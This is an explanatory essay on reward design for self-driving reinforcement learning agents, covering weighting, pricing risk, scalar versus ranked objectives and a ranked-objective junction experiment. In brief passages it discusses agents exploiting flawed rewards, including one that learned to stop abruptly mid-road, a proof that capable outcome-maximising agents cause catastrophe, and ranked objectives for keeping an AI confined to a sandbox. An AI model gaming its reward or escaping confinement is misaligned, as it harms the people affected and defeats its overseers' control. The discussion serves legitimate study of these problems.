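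The study also checked for overfitting, where a participant chose a reward that suited one algorithm and passed over one that worked better with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layouts, 15 had previously tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a demanding test, because participants could fail it on an algorithm they never intended to use. The study also used only one toy task, but that task was easier than driving because it had only four numbers to set, a known correct answer and no rare events.

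Better tests could make tuning more reliable. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that chooses the next test road for the designer. In experiments with a simulated designer, it led to better rewards than choosing roads at random or picking those that looked most difficult. One of the most revealing roads was nearly empty, with two other vehicles, and the car crashed on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of possible outcomes matches a person's. Knox and colleagues found this kind of check missing, although it can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

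### When the exact weights hardly matter

Some systems are less sensitive to their weights. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores possible paths for the next four seconds on collisions, distance from other vehicles, progress and comfort. On a benchmark of difficult driving scenes, changing the weights had only a minor effect on the planner's overall score. Removing a term caused a noticeable drop, and removing the progress term caused the largest. Removing the collision terms hurt performance more on a set of lane-change scenes, where cars interact more, than on the first benchmark.

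The planner uses this reward to choose among 128 paths from a rule-based generator, not to learn. All of the paths already respect the speed limit and stay on the road. Distelzweig and colleagues also kept the weights within sensible ratios and never gave comfort more weight than progress. In their standard settings, a collision subtracts 1.5 points before averaging over the other vehicle's possible paths, while full progress and perfect comfort together add about 0.4. Even if the weights on progress and comfort were doubled, the two together would not offset the penalty for a certain collision.

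The small set of paths probably matters as much as the weights, because a planner that can pick only sensible paths has little opportunity to exploit a bad reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result about much more capable AI in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, outcome-based objective will cause a catastrophe, whereas limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces good results. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can try far more kinds of behaviour than this planner, so rough weights that work for the planner may not work for the agent.

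### Leaving something out

Removing a term from the reward creates a problem that better weights can't solve. Suppose a car can drive more roughly to save time. At roughness $x$, the time saved adds $4\sqrt{x}$ points and the passengers' discomfort subtracts $x$ points. The true benefit, $4\sqrt{x} - x$, is greatest at $x = 4$, where it is 4. It falls to zero at $x = 16$ and to −5 at $x = 25$. A reward that counts only the time saved keeps rising, so the agent drives as roughly as the car allows. Doubling or halving the weight on time doesn't change this, because the reward has no term for discomfort to weigh against it.

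Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so cutting back on one attribute always makes room for more of another. The agent's objective includes only some of the attributes. If the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could still trade some of an omitted attribute for more of an included one.

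That need not be a disaster, since people may not care much about the omitted attribute or its lowest value may be tolerable. The main theorem therefore adds a condition. Let $C(s) \le 0$ describe the states $s$ that resources allow, and let $U(s)$ be their true value to people. The condition is that the set

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

is compact for every level $u$, which means roughly that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. Diminishing returns on each attribute, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to ensure this. The theorem then states that optimising any incomplete objective eventually brings the true value down to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds however low $u$ is and whatever weights the objective gives to the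 attributes it includes.

Driving fits the model only partly. A car can brake only so hard, so the discomfort it can cause is limited. Giving up comfort also doesn't always improve something else, since a car already at the speed limit gains little from jerky driving. And in practice, one term can stand in for another. A larger penalty on energy use discourages hard acceleration, which also protects passengers when the reward has no term for their comfort. In the model, every attribute can fall separately, so a designer can't count on such links. In a car, relying on this one works only if the agent never finds a way to save energy while frightening its passengers.

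Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this problem. The first is for the agent to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Improving the incomplete objective then also improves the true value, though this is hard to arrange for attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for a person to keep updating the objective so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement for as long as some attributes matter more than others, if the agent changes the world slowly enough and doesn't reduce the omitted attributes for no gain. This result gives some support to trial and error, at least when designers watch an agent drive and notice something they forgot to include.

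An objective that includes everything people care about can still be unsafe if its weights trade those things off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such objectives in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. An agent with one of these objectives ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. But for any point on that frontier, however little people value it, some objective of this kind leads there. In their example, a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist and do not estimate how likely a designer is to choose one. Their result also allows extreme rates, while Distelzweig and colleagues varied theirs within sensible limits,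 so the two results are compatible.

### Pricing everything in money

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, which would let designers use existing exchange rates instead of inventing their own. The reward would be the expected change in net profit, added up over everyone with a stake in the trip. Designers would value outcomes without a market price at what people are willing to pay for them. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system trained this way, but they were surprised by how many outcomes already had a usable price.

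The best-known figure is the value of a statistical life, which was 11.6 million dollars for 2020. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in its March 2026 version, gives 14.2 million dollars for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure represents what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If people would each pay 1,420 dollars to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is 14.2 million dollars. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, stresses that this is not the economic loss from a death, although early versions were based on lost earnings.

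The department also assigns values to injuries and, as its *Economic Values Used in Analyses* explains, to travel time. These values are enough to set some of the most important weights. If an hour of travel time is worth, hypothetically, 20 dollars, then a death is equivalent to 710,000 hours of travel, or about 81 years. In the hypothetical commute at the start of the comparison of weights, a collision was equivalent to less than 17 hours. Not every collision is fatal, but a designer who had started from the department's values would have noticed how far apart these two figures are.

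Pricing outcomes in dollars doesn't solve the problem that accidents are rare. If a car causes a death on 1 trip in 10 million, the expected cost is 1.42 dollars per trip, which can reasonably be weighed against fuel and a few minutes' delay. But the variance of the return is about 20 million, so estimating the average to within 10 cents would take about 2 billion trips. Pricing also leaves out any outcome that nobody thought to list.

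Prices also fit the law poorly. Suppose speeding carries a 200-dollar fine and the police catch 1 speeding trip in 1,000. The expected fine is 20 cents, while a minute saved is worth 33 cents, so the car speeds whenever it can save a minute and the added risk costs less than 13 cents. Most people think drivers should obey the speed limit even if they can afford the fine. The designer could raise the price of an offence until the car never commits one, but that price would come from a decision to obey the law, not from market data or an agency's estimate. Pricing every offence this way could also leave the car stuck behind a broken-down lorry because passing would mean crossing a solid line.

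The remaining difficulty is that the person who bears the risk may not be the one who benefits. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* notes that people take safety into account when they choose jobs and buy products. In those cases, the person who accepts a risk usually gets something for it, such as higher pay or a lower price. A pedestrian gets nothing from a stranger's faster trip. If driving more aggressively saves a passenger five minutes, worth 1.67 dollars, and adds a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a pedestrian, at a cost of 1.42 dollars, the reward favours the aggressive driving by 25 cents. The designer could reverse this result by counting risks to pedestrians at twice the standard value, but can't tell from the official figures whether to do so.

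## Are there driving goals that no single reward can express?

Even if a designer listed every component and had unlimited time to adjust the weights, a single number might be unable to express what the designer wants. Researchers have debated this for years, mostly for goals in general rather than for driving.

### Is one reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an agent maximising one scalar reward in a rich environment could develop every ability we associate with intelligence. Its best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 0 until the last move, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had given openings, tactics and endgames separate objectives and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned to balance attack against defence without anyone setting a weight for either. If driving were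 like Go, designers could stop weighing components and let the agent learn the balance from its true goal. The paper also notes that a weighted combination of objectives is itself a scalar, and that a method for maximising any reward also solves special cases such as learning with several objectives.

Unlike attack and defence in a game, which are both means to winning, arriving on time and not hitting a pedestrian are separate goals, and driving has no final score that already combines them.

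Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that most real tasks have goals that no single reward can express. One of their examples is a self-driving car, for which the right tradeoff between travel time, energy use and expected harm may not follow a fixed rate. They point out that weighted sums cannot reach some compromises and that no scalar can represent a strict ranking of objectives. They also argue that methods for vector rewards are more general. Because a scalar is a vector with one entry, these methods also work for scalar rewards, but not the other way around.

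The two papers address partly different questions. Silver and colleagues ask how ability arises, and they think many different rewards would produce it. A car could become a very skilled driver under a reward that equates a collision with 17 hours of travel. Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which they mention only in passing, matters more for reward design. It holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward.

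### Compromises that a weighted sum never picks

Suppose a car can follow one of three policies, each scored from 0 to 1 on safety and progress. Safety has weight $w$ and progress has weight $1-w$.

| Policy | Safety | Progress | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0 | $w$ |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fast | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ |

Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so no choice of $w$ selects the balanced policy. If it scored 0.6 on both objectives, equal weights would select it. Vamplew and colleagues describe the general problem as a dent in the Pareto frontier. A weighted sum can select policies where the frontier bulges outwards, but never one inside a dent.

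A designer who cares only about average scores loses nothing when the weighted sum never selects the balanced policy, provided the car can toss a coin before each trip. If it drives cautiously on heads and fast on tails, it averages 0.5 on both scores and beats the balanced policy on each. The loss matters only if every single trip has to be balanced. Suppose a trip is worth the lower of its two scores. Then every cautious or fast trip is worth 0, even if the car chose it by coin toss, while a balanced trip is worth 0.4.

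Which view is right depends on the component. For injuries, the average seems the natural measure, since the aim is for fewer people in a city to be hurt over a year, and the coin toss is safer on average than the balanced policy. The average is a poor measure of passenger experience, because a passenger whose trips alternate between useless and terrifying is badly served even if the average is acceptable.

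A single reward can still produce balanced trips. The designer can set the reward at the end of each trip to the lower of the two totals, and include both running totals in the agent's observations so that its actions can depend on which is lower. This reward is a scalar but not a weighted sum of the components. The same is true of the rewards in CaRL and *Beyond Policy Support*, which multiply progress by quality factors.

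It is harder to satisfy a designer who wants to balance the two averages, for example by making the lower one as high as possible. The coin toss is then the best policy. But its expected return under any scalar reward is the mean of the returns from cautious and fast driving, so at best it ties with both.

### What has to be true of the designer's preferences

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which preferences a single number can represent. Their theory is about lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached. A driving policy is a lottery over trips. If the designer's preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function $u$ such that the designer prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility:

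$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B), \qquad u\big(pA + (1-p)B\big) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(B)$$

Here $A \succsim B$ means that the designer likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $pA + (1-p)B$ is a lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise. If a preference breaks any of the axioms, no such function exists. Adding a constant to $u$ or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the preferences it represents. Abel and Ho (2026) stress in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning until someone connects it to a preference.

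Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the designer either prefers one or judges them equally good. Having no view on how they compare violates the axiom, and a designer may have no view on how a small risk to a cyclist compares with a larger risk to a passenger who chose to travel. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. If the designer prefers the motorway to the back roads, a 10% chance that the trip is cancelled whichever route the car takes should not reverse the preference. A designer who wants balanced averages violates this axiom. Such a designer considers cautious driving and fast driving equally bad, since each has a lowest average of 0. Independence then requires a coin toss between them to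 be just as bad, but the designer prefers the coin toss.

Continuity matters most for safety. If a quick trip is better than a slow one, and a slow trip is better than a fatal crash, continuity requires a break-even risk, which is the probability of a crash at which the designer is indifferent between a certain slow trip and a quick one that carries that risk. At the prices used earlier for travel time and a statistical life, the break-even risk for saving five minutes is about 1 in 8.5 million. A designer can reject that figure and still accept continuity, which requires only that some break-even risk exists.

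### Putting safety first

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that expected utility still works for a preference that satisfies the other three axioms but not continuity, except that each utility is a list of numbers instead of one. The lists are compared lexicographically, like words in a dictionary, so the second number counts only when the first is tied. A ranked objective is therefore a coherent kind of preference, and the only kind that remains when continuity alone fails.

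Hausner's theorem leaves open how long the list must be. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) give a simple condition under which two numbers are enough, in a theoretical paper that happens to share the title *Beyond Scalar Rewards* with the driving study by Abouelazm and colleagues. They single out one outcome, $o^\dagger$, as critically unsafe. Their "Safety First" axiom states that for any two lotteries $p$ and $q$ that are certain to be safe, and any probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

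$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q$$

In words, the best safe trip becomes worse than the worst safe trip as soon as it carries any chance of disaster, however small.

Under such a preference, the designer chooses a quick trip over a slow, safe one when the quick trip's chance of disaster is exactly zero, but chooses the slow trip if that chance is even one in a trillion. No probability of disaster makes the designer indifferent between the two, so continuity fails and no scalar utility can represent the preference. The two-number version assigns $(0, u'(o))$ to a safe outcome $o$, where $u'(o)$ is its ordinary utility, and $(-1, 0)$ to the disaster. The expected first number of any lottery is then minus its probability of disaster.

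Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to agents that collect reward step by step. If an ordinary event $e$ comes before the rest of a trip, $\tau$, then

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\; (1 + u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big)$$

The factor $1 + u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the trip stays safe, and $\gamma(e)$ acts as a discount. A trip that is certain to end in disaster is worth $(-1, 0)$ no matter how far the car gets first. Under CARLA's published reward, by contrast, a car that crashed halfway kept the 501 points it had earned.

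Even without lotteries, a single number cannot represent a ranking that always puts safety before progress if safety can take any value between 0 and 1. Each level of safety would need its own interval on the number line, to fit the different amounts of progress possible at that level, and the intervals could not overlap. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are fewer fractions than levels of safety.

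### Which objectives reduce to one reward?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Researchers call such rewards Markovian, and most driving rewards are of this type. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on component $i$. An objective is a rule that uses these returns to put all policies in order, from worst to best. Skalse and Abate prove that if one Markovian reward produces the same order in the same environment, then a weighted sum does too:

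$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_i(s,a)$$

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a sum over all situations and actions, with each reward multiplied by how often the policy encounters that situation and action, discounting later occasions. The return is therefore linear in these discounted frequencies. If two policies tie on every component, the order must treat them as equal, so the single reward must give them equal returns. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the components.

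A goal that cannot be rewritten as a weighted sum of its components therefore has no equivalent single reward. A strict ranking of the components has none if at least two of them matter and they are neither equivalent nor exact opposites. Maximising the lowest component has none unless the same component is always lowest. Except in trivial cases, there is also no equivalent reward for meeting as many targets as possible, or for maximising one component while keeping another within a limit.

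The theorem assumes that all components share a discount factor, so it doesn't cover designs like Li and Czarnecki's. Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 result by Silviu Pitis and colleagues showing that even a plain sum can be impossible to express as a single reward when the discount factors differ. With a factor of 0.9 for collisions and 0.99 for progress, the weight of a collision relative to progress at the same step is less than 1% as large 50 steps ahead as it is now. An agent that followed a plan made at the start would therefore give collisions less and less weight relative to progress as the trip went on.

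The answer depends heavily on whether the reward must rank every pair of policies correctly. If it only has to make the right policy come out best, little difficulty remains. For any policy that always picks the same action in the same situation, the designer can give 0 for that action and −1 for every other. Silver and colleagues likewise write that a suitable reward can, in principle, induce any behaviour. But to write the 0/−1 reward, the designer must already know what the car should do in every situation, which leaves nothing to learn. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

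Some goals cannot meet even the weaker requirement. For example, no Markovian reward can express the goal "always go in the same direction" when either direction is acceptable, because any reward that makes always going left and always going right both optimal also makes switching between them optimal. A driving version would be a rule that cars may pass an obstacle on either side as long as they always choose the same side. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markovian reward exists for a given task in a small, known environment, and construct one if it does.

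Skalse and Abate also consider goals about what the agent could do, such as never entering a state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one. Good drivers follow such a rule when they drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. For each environment, some ordinary reward expresses the goal, but no single reward does so in every environment. A penalty based on stopping distances for dry roads is wrong on ice, unless the designer made the reward depend on the road surface.

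### Goals that depend on what has already happened

Silver and colleagues list aversion to risk among the things a scalar reward can represent. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markovian reward usually cannot represent it. Most people would take 5 points for certain over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a curved utility function, under which each extra point is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that if two Markovian rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the return from one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A designer therefore cannot apply a curved utility function to the return by rewriting the reward for each step.

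Both papers can be right, because they define reward differently. Silver and colleagues allow the reward to depend on everything that has happened so far, while Skalse and Abate allow it to depend only on the present. For example, whether a risky overtake is worthwhile may depend on how late the car already is, and a reward based only on the present cannot reflect this unless lateness is part of the state.

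Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly what this costs. If a preference satisfies the four axioms, some reward expresses it. The designer can take the utility of the trip so far, including the latest step, and subtract what it was before that step. In general, this reward depends on the whole history. For a Markovian reward to be enough, the preference must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In the case without discounting, it states that if two futures are equally likely, the designer doesn't mind which of them has an extra step added at the start. With all five axioms, utility takes the familiar form

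$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is a step, $h$ is everything after it and the discount may vary from step to step. The five axioms are also necessary, so the reward hypothesis is true of the goals that satisfy them and false of the rest.

Ordinary driving goals can break the fifth axiom. A passenger may forgive one hard braking but feel sick after five, so the harm from each one depends on how many came before. The usual fixed penalty for each hard braking can't express this, but a scalar reward can if the state includes a count of hard brakings. Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state also fixes one of their examples of risk aversion. Abel and Ho describe recent work that uses a similar method for goals such as keeping a total within a range.

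More memory doesn't help with a strict ranking or with balanced averages, which break continuity and independence. Constrained problems can break both axioms.

### A large enough weight

The obvious reply on behalf of the scalar is that a designer who wants safety first can make its weight enormous. In a finite problem this works. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a ranked objective in such a problem, with discounting, always has a best policy that involves no randomness. There are only finitely many policies of that kind, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in safety between any two of them, $\delta$, and a largest difference in progress, $M$. With any weight

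$$w > \frac{M}{\delta}$$

even the smallest gain in safety outweighs the largest possible loss of progress, and the weighted sum selects the same policy as the ranking.

Suppose that policies differ by at most 20 minutes in travel time and by at least one in a million in their chance of a fatal crash. For safety to always come first, the weight on a fatal crash must exceed 20 million minutes of travel time. At 20 dollars an hour, the official value of a life is equivalent to about 43 million minutes, so a car using that value would already put safety first. If the smallest difference in risk were one in 100 million, the weight would have to exceed 2 billion minutes, far more than the official value.

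Skalse and Abate point out that a designer needs to know something about the achievable values in advance to choose such a weight. A weight that works in one town may not work in another. Using such a weight also brings back the slow learning that comes with rare, huge penalties.

The large weight also doesn't reproduce the whole order, which is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem. In the same example, one policy takes 20 minutes longer than necessary and never crashes. Another is quick, but on a randomly chosen one in a thousand trips it accepts a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash. The slow policy comes first in the ranking. With a weight of just over 20 million minutes, the risk adds a penalty of only about 0.02 minutes to the quick policy, which therefore comes out well ahead in the weighted sum. Many people would also prefer the quick policy.

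When the car can choose from a continuous range, even the best policy may differ. Let a car gain $v$ points for driving at a fraction $v$ of the speed limit, with a crash probability of $v^2/1000$ and a crash penalty of $w$. Its expected return is

$$v - \frac{w\,v^2}{1000}$$

When the penalty $w$ is at least 500 points, the best speed is $v = 500/w$, as a fraction of the speed limit. A penalty of 1,000 points makes the best speed half the limit and a penalty of a million makes it 0.05% of the limit, but no finite penalty makes it zero. Under the ranking, the best speed is exactly zero because any movement carries some risk.

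### Does anyone rank safety first?

That last result is an argument against the ranking, at least as a description of what people want from a car. Anyone who drives to a shop accepts some risk of a fatal crash in exchange for getting there, so they have a break-even point even if they cannot name it. Their preferences therefore satisfy continuity and violate the Safety First axiom.

Even if the passenger has already decided to travel and the car only has to rank the ways of making the trip, it would take an hour's detour to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk if it ranked safety strictly above progress. Designers can avoid this by treating small differences in safety as ties, but they then have to decide how small, which is again a judgement about how much risk progress is worth.

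Shakerinava and colleagues concede that ranked objectives suit only goals that nobody would trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice. They also accept that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. They suggest using ranked objectives, for example, to keep an AI system confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Ranked objectives fit this task better than driving if the system can do useful work without any chance of escaping, because a moving car always carries some risk.

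It seems that a scalar reward can represent how people treat traffic law, although a fixed penalty for each offence cannot. Traffic law looks like a more promising case for ranking because most people object to speeding even by drivers who can afford the fine. But they would also cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry, which suggests that they weigh breaking the rule heavily and that the weight depends on the situation.

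Completeness may be harder to defend than continuity. A manufacturer, a passenger and a cyclist might each have clear preferences but have none as a group. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if each person's preferences have a utility function, the group's preferences have one too, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. This supports weighted sums across people, but it assumes that the group has settled its preferences, and it doesn't determine how much weight the cyclist should get.

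### Missing numbers or a missing form?

A suitable scalar reward, then, probably exists for most of what people want from a car. It may need to depend on earlier parts of the trip and weight outcomes differently in different situations, so it may look quite unlike a sum of fixed penalties. The clear exceptions are strict rankings, which few people seem to hold about driving, and goals about averages, such as a cap on the collision rate across a fleet.

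The failures in published rewards mostly involve goals that a single reward can express. Seven of nine rewards scored a crash above staying parked, but a larger collision penalty would have put the two in the right order. The designers lacked either the right number or a way to train an agent on it. They would still have had to find the right numbers if they had used a ranking with tolerances or a constraint.

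Knowing that a good reward exists does little to help a designer find it. Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that builds a reward from a preference satisfying their five axioms, but the designer has to supply the preference. Few people could say whether the largest risk they would accept to save five minutes is one in a million or one in 100 million. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends that researchers consider other ways of stating goals, including constraints, risk measures and logical rules.

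Vamplew and colleagues give another argument for separate rewards, which applies even if a perfect scalar exists. The engineers who build a car are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and they may not bear responsibility for how it is used. Whoever decides how to balance the car's goals needs to see how each tradeoff would affect its driving, and to find out after an accident which tradeoff it made. An agent that has learned only a total can report little more than that its action had the highest expected return. Vamplew and colleagues also expect separate rewards to be easier to write than one reward that captures everything, but offer no experimental evidence.

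## How can safety, traffic rules and comfort be learned separately and ranked?

In 2018, Li and Czarnecki tested separate rewards at a simulated road junction. Their car learned one value function for safety and another for traffic rules, and used a ranking to resolve conflicts between them.

### Reasons for learning objectives separately

Li and Czarnecki separated the objectives to help exploration as well as to avoid weights. An agent that starts by acting at random may hardly ever reach the junction, so it may never learn who has to give way there. If each objective has its own values, the agent can stick to actions it already rates as safe and explore only to learn the traffic rules.

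Each objective also requires less information than the whole task. Avoiding collisions depends on where the other vehicles are and how they are moving, but not on which of them has priority. Obeying the rules at a junction depends on the car's speed and lane, its distance from the junction and which vehicles have priority. If only the rules change, the designer can retrain the part trained on them and keep the rest.

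Some behaviour is also easy to describe, so the designer can write it by hand. Hand-written and learned objectives can be combined because each one only has to supply a list of acceptable actions, which can come from a neural network or a few lines of code.

### From a fixed threshold to a moving one

Under a strict ranking, traffic rules and comfort would hardly ever matter, because two actions rarely have exactly the same estimated risk.

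*Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) treats policies as tied once they meet a threshold on the first objective, so that the second objective can decide between them. In its example, a donkey stands between two plates of food. Whenever it eats from one plate, someone may steal the other, and a donkey that refuses to lose either plate never moves and starves. The paper sets a critical amount of food, enough to stay alive, and treats all policies that provide at least that much as equally good. Among those, the donkey should choose the one that loses the fewest plates.

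Their method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, cuts off the value of each objective at a threshold $\tau_i$:

$$\hat{Q}_i(s,a) = \min\big(\tau_i,\ Q_i(s,a)\big)$$

The agent keeps the actions whose value on the top objective, capped at a threshold, is highest. From those, it keeps the best on the next objective, and so on down the ranking. The lowest-ranked objective needs no threshold.

Li and Czarnecki found several problems with using this method in deep networks. The method directly learns values capped at the threshold and applies the cap at every update, which removes overestimates but leaves underestimates. With a threshold of −0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, underestimating the next state's value by just over 0.002 is enough to push a safe action below the threshold. Deep networks also often learn values far from the true ones, so a fixed threshold may be in the wrong place.

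They therefore learned ordinary values and measured the threshold from the best action available at that moment. Let $A_0(s)$ be all the actions the car could take in state $s$. Each objective then passes on a shorter list:

$$A_i(s) = \Big\{a \in A_{i-1}(s) : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s)} Q_i(s,a') + \tau_i\Big\}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is zero or negative and sets how much worse an action may be than the best one. At least one action is always allowed, even when every option is bad. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a journey to illustrate the difference between fixed and relative thresholds. Arriving within 30 minutes is a fixed threshold, while taking at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time is a relative one.

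The ranking also affects learning. When the agent estimates how well an action will turn out for traffic rules, it assumes that its later actions will come from the list that safety allows. The estimate therefore doesn't include getting into the right lane by a manoeuvre that the safety filter would block. To explore, the agent picks one objective and takes a random action from the list passed down by the objectives above it.

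In a hypothetical case, a car has to move into the turning lane before a junction, and both thresholds are −0.2. Braking is the safest action but will probably leave the car in the wrong lane.

| Action | Safety | Law | Safety + 20 × law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.02 | −0.30 | −6.02 |
| Hold speed | −0.10 | −0.05 | −1.10 |
| Accelerate | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

The best safety value is −0.02, so the safety filter removes accelerating, which scores below −0.22. Of the two remaining actions, holding speed has the better law value, −0.05, so the law filter removes braking, which scores below −0.25. The car therefore holds its speed. A weighted sum that counts law 20 times as much as safety picks accelerating, the most dangerous action.

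That weight is a poor choice, and better ones are easy to find. The sum also makes the car hold its speed with any weight on law between about one third and eight times the weight on safety. But in a sum, a large enough weight on law, or a large enough gain in lawfulness, can offset any amount of risk, whereas the filter rules out accelerating however well it scores on law.

### The junction experiment

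Li and Czarnecki tested the method in SUMO, a traffic simulator, at an intersection where a major road crosses a minor one. The car could choose among nine actions: three strengths of braking, three of acceleration, holding its speed, and changing lane to the left or right. It considered up to 32 surrounding vehicles.

The ranking had four objectives, and the car had to learn only the second and third. The top objective was a hand-written rule that blocked impossible lane changes, such as moving left where there is no left lane, and any lane change inside the junction. The second was safety, with a penalty of 1 for a collision or for being less than three seconds from one and getting closer. The third was traffic rules, with a penalty of 1 for failing to give way, up to 1 for being in the wrong lane, and 0.02 for failing to proceed when the car had priority. The last was another hand-written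 rule, which favored accelerating up to the speed limit without extreme actions or lane changes.

For comparison, Li and Czarnecki trained an agent on a weighted sum of the same rewards. They also trained another agent with ranked objectives, which split safety further by vehicle. They tested each agent on 1,000 random trips.

| Agent | Collisions | Failures to give way | Wrong lane for turning |
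|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, safety split by vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The first two agents trained for 30 hours, while the third had stopped improving after 18. The third agent collided on 3.5% of trips on a ring road it had never seen. At one stage of training, the agent with the weighted sum seemed to be getting safer, but videos showed it had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait for all the traffic to clear.

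Splitting safety by vehicle, which Li and Czarnecki call factoring, uses the fact that a collision usually involves only one other car. The network estimates a separate safety value for each surrounding vehicle $i$, from that vehicle's state $s_i$ and the car's own state $s_e$. The safety value of an action is the lowest of these:

$$Q_{\text{safety}}(s,a) = \min_i\, Q_i\big((s_e, s_i),\, a\big)$$

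If braking scores −0.05 for the car ahead and −0.40 for the car close behind, its safety value is the lower of the two, −0.40. The agent learns from up to 32 vehicles in every scene, and what it learns about one applies to the others. It needed about 500,000 training steps to reach a good policy, compared with 3 million for the other ranked agent, although each step took nearly twice as long. But taking the lowest value ignores risks that add up, so three vehicles at −0.15 each count the same as one.

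The drop from 32.9% to 3.6% doesn't measure the benefit of splitting the reward, because the agents also differed in other ways. The last part of the drop, from 10.9% to 3.6%, came from factoring, which Li and Czarnecki did not try with a single reward. The ranked agents also had a separate network for each learned objective, each with only the inputs it needed, while the scalar agent used one network for everything. Hand-written rules covered two of the ranked agents' objectives from the start.

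The agents were also tuned differently. Li and Czarnecki adjusted the safety threshold by hand, using the training set, after the agent had learned its values. They report that other weights did not make the scalar agent significantly better, but they don't say which weights they tried or how many. They concede that good weights might exist and note that each new set requires retraining the agent. Adjusting a threshold without retraining is an advantage of separate values, but it makes the comparison less even.

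The experiment shows that a ranked agent can learn a task on which one particular scalar agent did badly. Even the best agent crashed on about one trip in 28, so the result is not evidence that either agent is close to safe.

### Small losses add up

For the relative threshold, Li and Czarnecki give a guarantee. Whatever the car chooses from the actions that pass the filter, its value on objective $i$ satisfies

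$$V_i^{\pi}(s) \ \ge\ \max_{\pi'} V_i^{\pi'}(s) + \frac{\tau_i}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\pi'$ can be any policy that the higher objectives allow. The division by $1-\gamma$ appears because the car can use the whole threshold again at every step. With a threshold of −0.2 and a discount factor of 0.95, the losses can add up to

$$0.2 \times (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \ldots) = \frac{0.2}{0.05} = 4$$

If a crash carries a penalty of 1 point and ends the trip, a car that crashes immediately scores only 1 point less than a perfect driver. A guarantee of staying within 4 points of the best therefore doesn't rule out a crash. To rule out a car that is certain to crash, the threshold would have to be below 0.05. To keep the added risk of a crash below one in a thousand, it would have to be about 0.00005, and the filter would then reject nearly every action except the safest.

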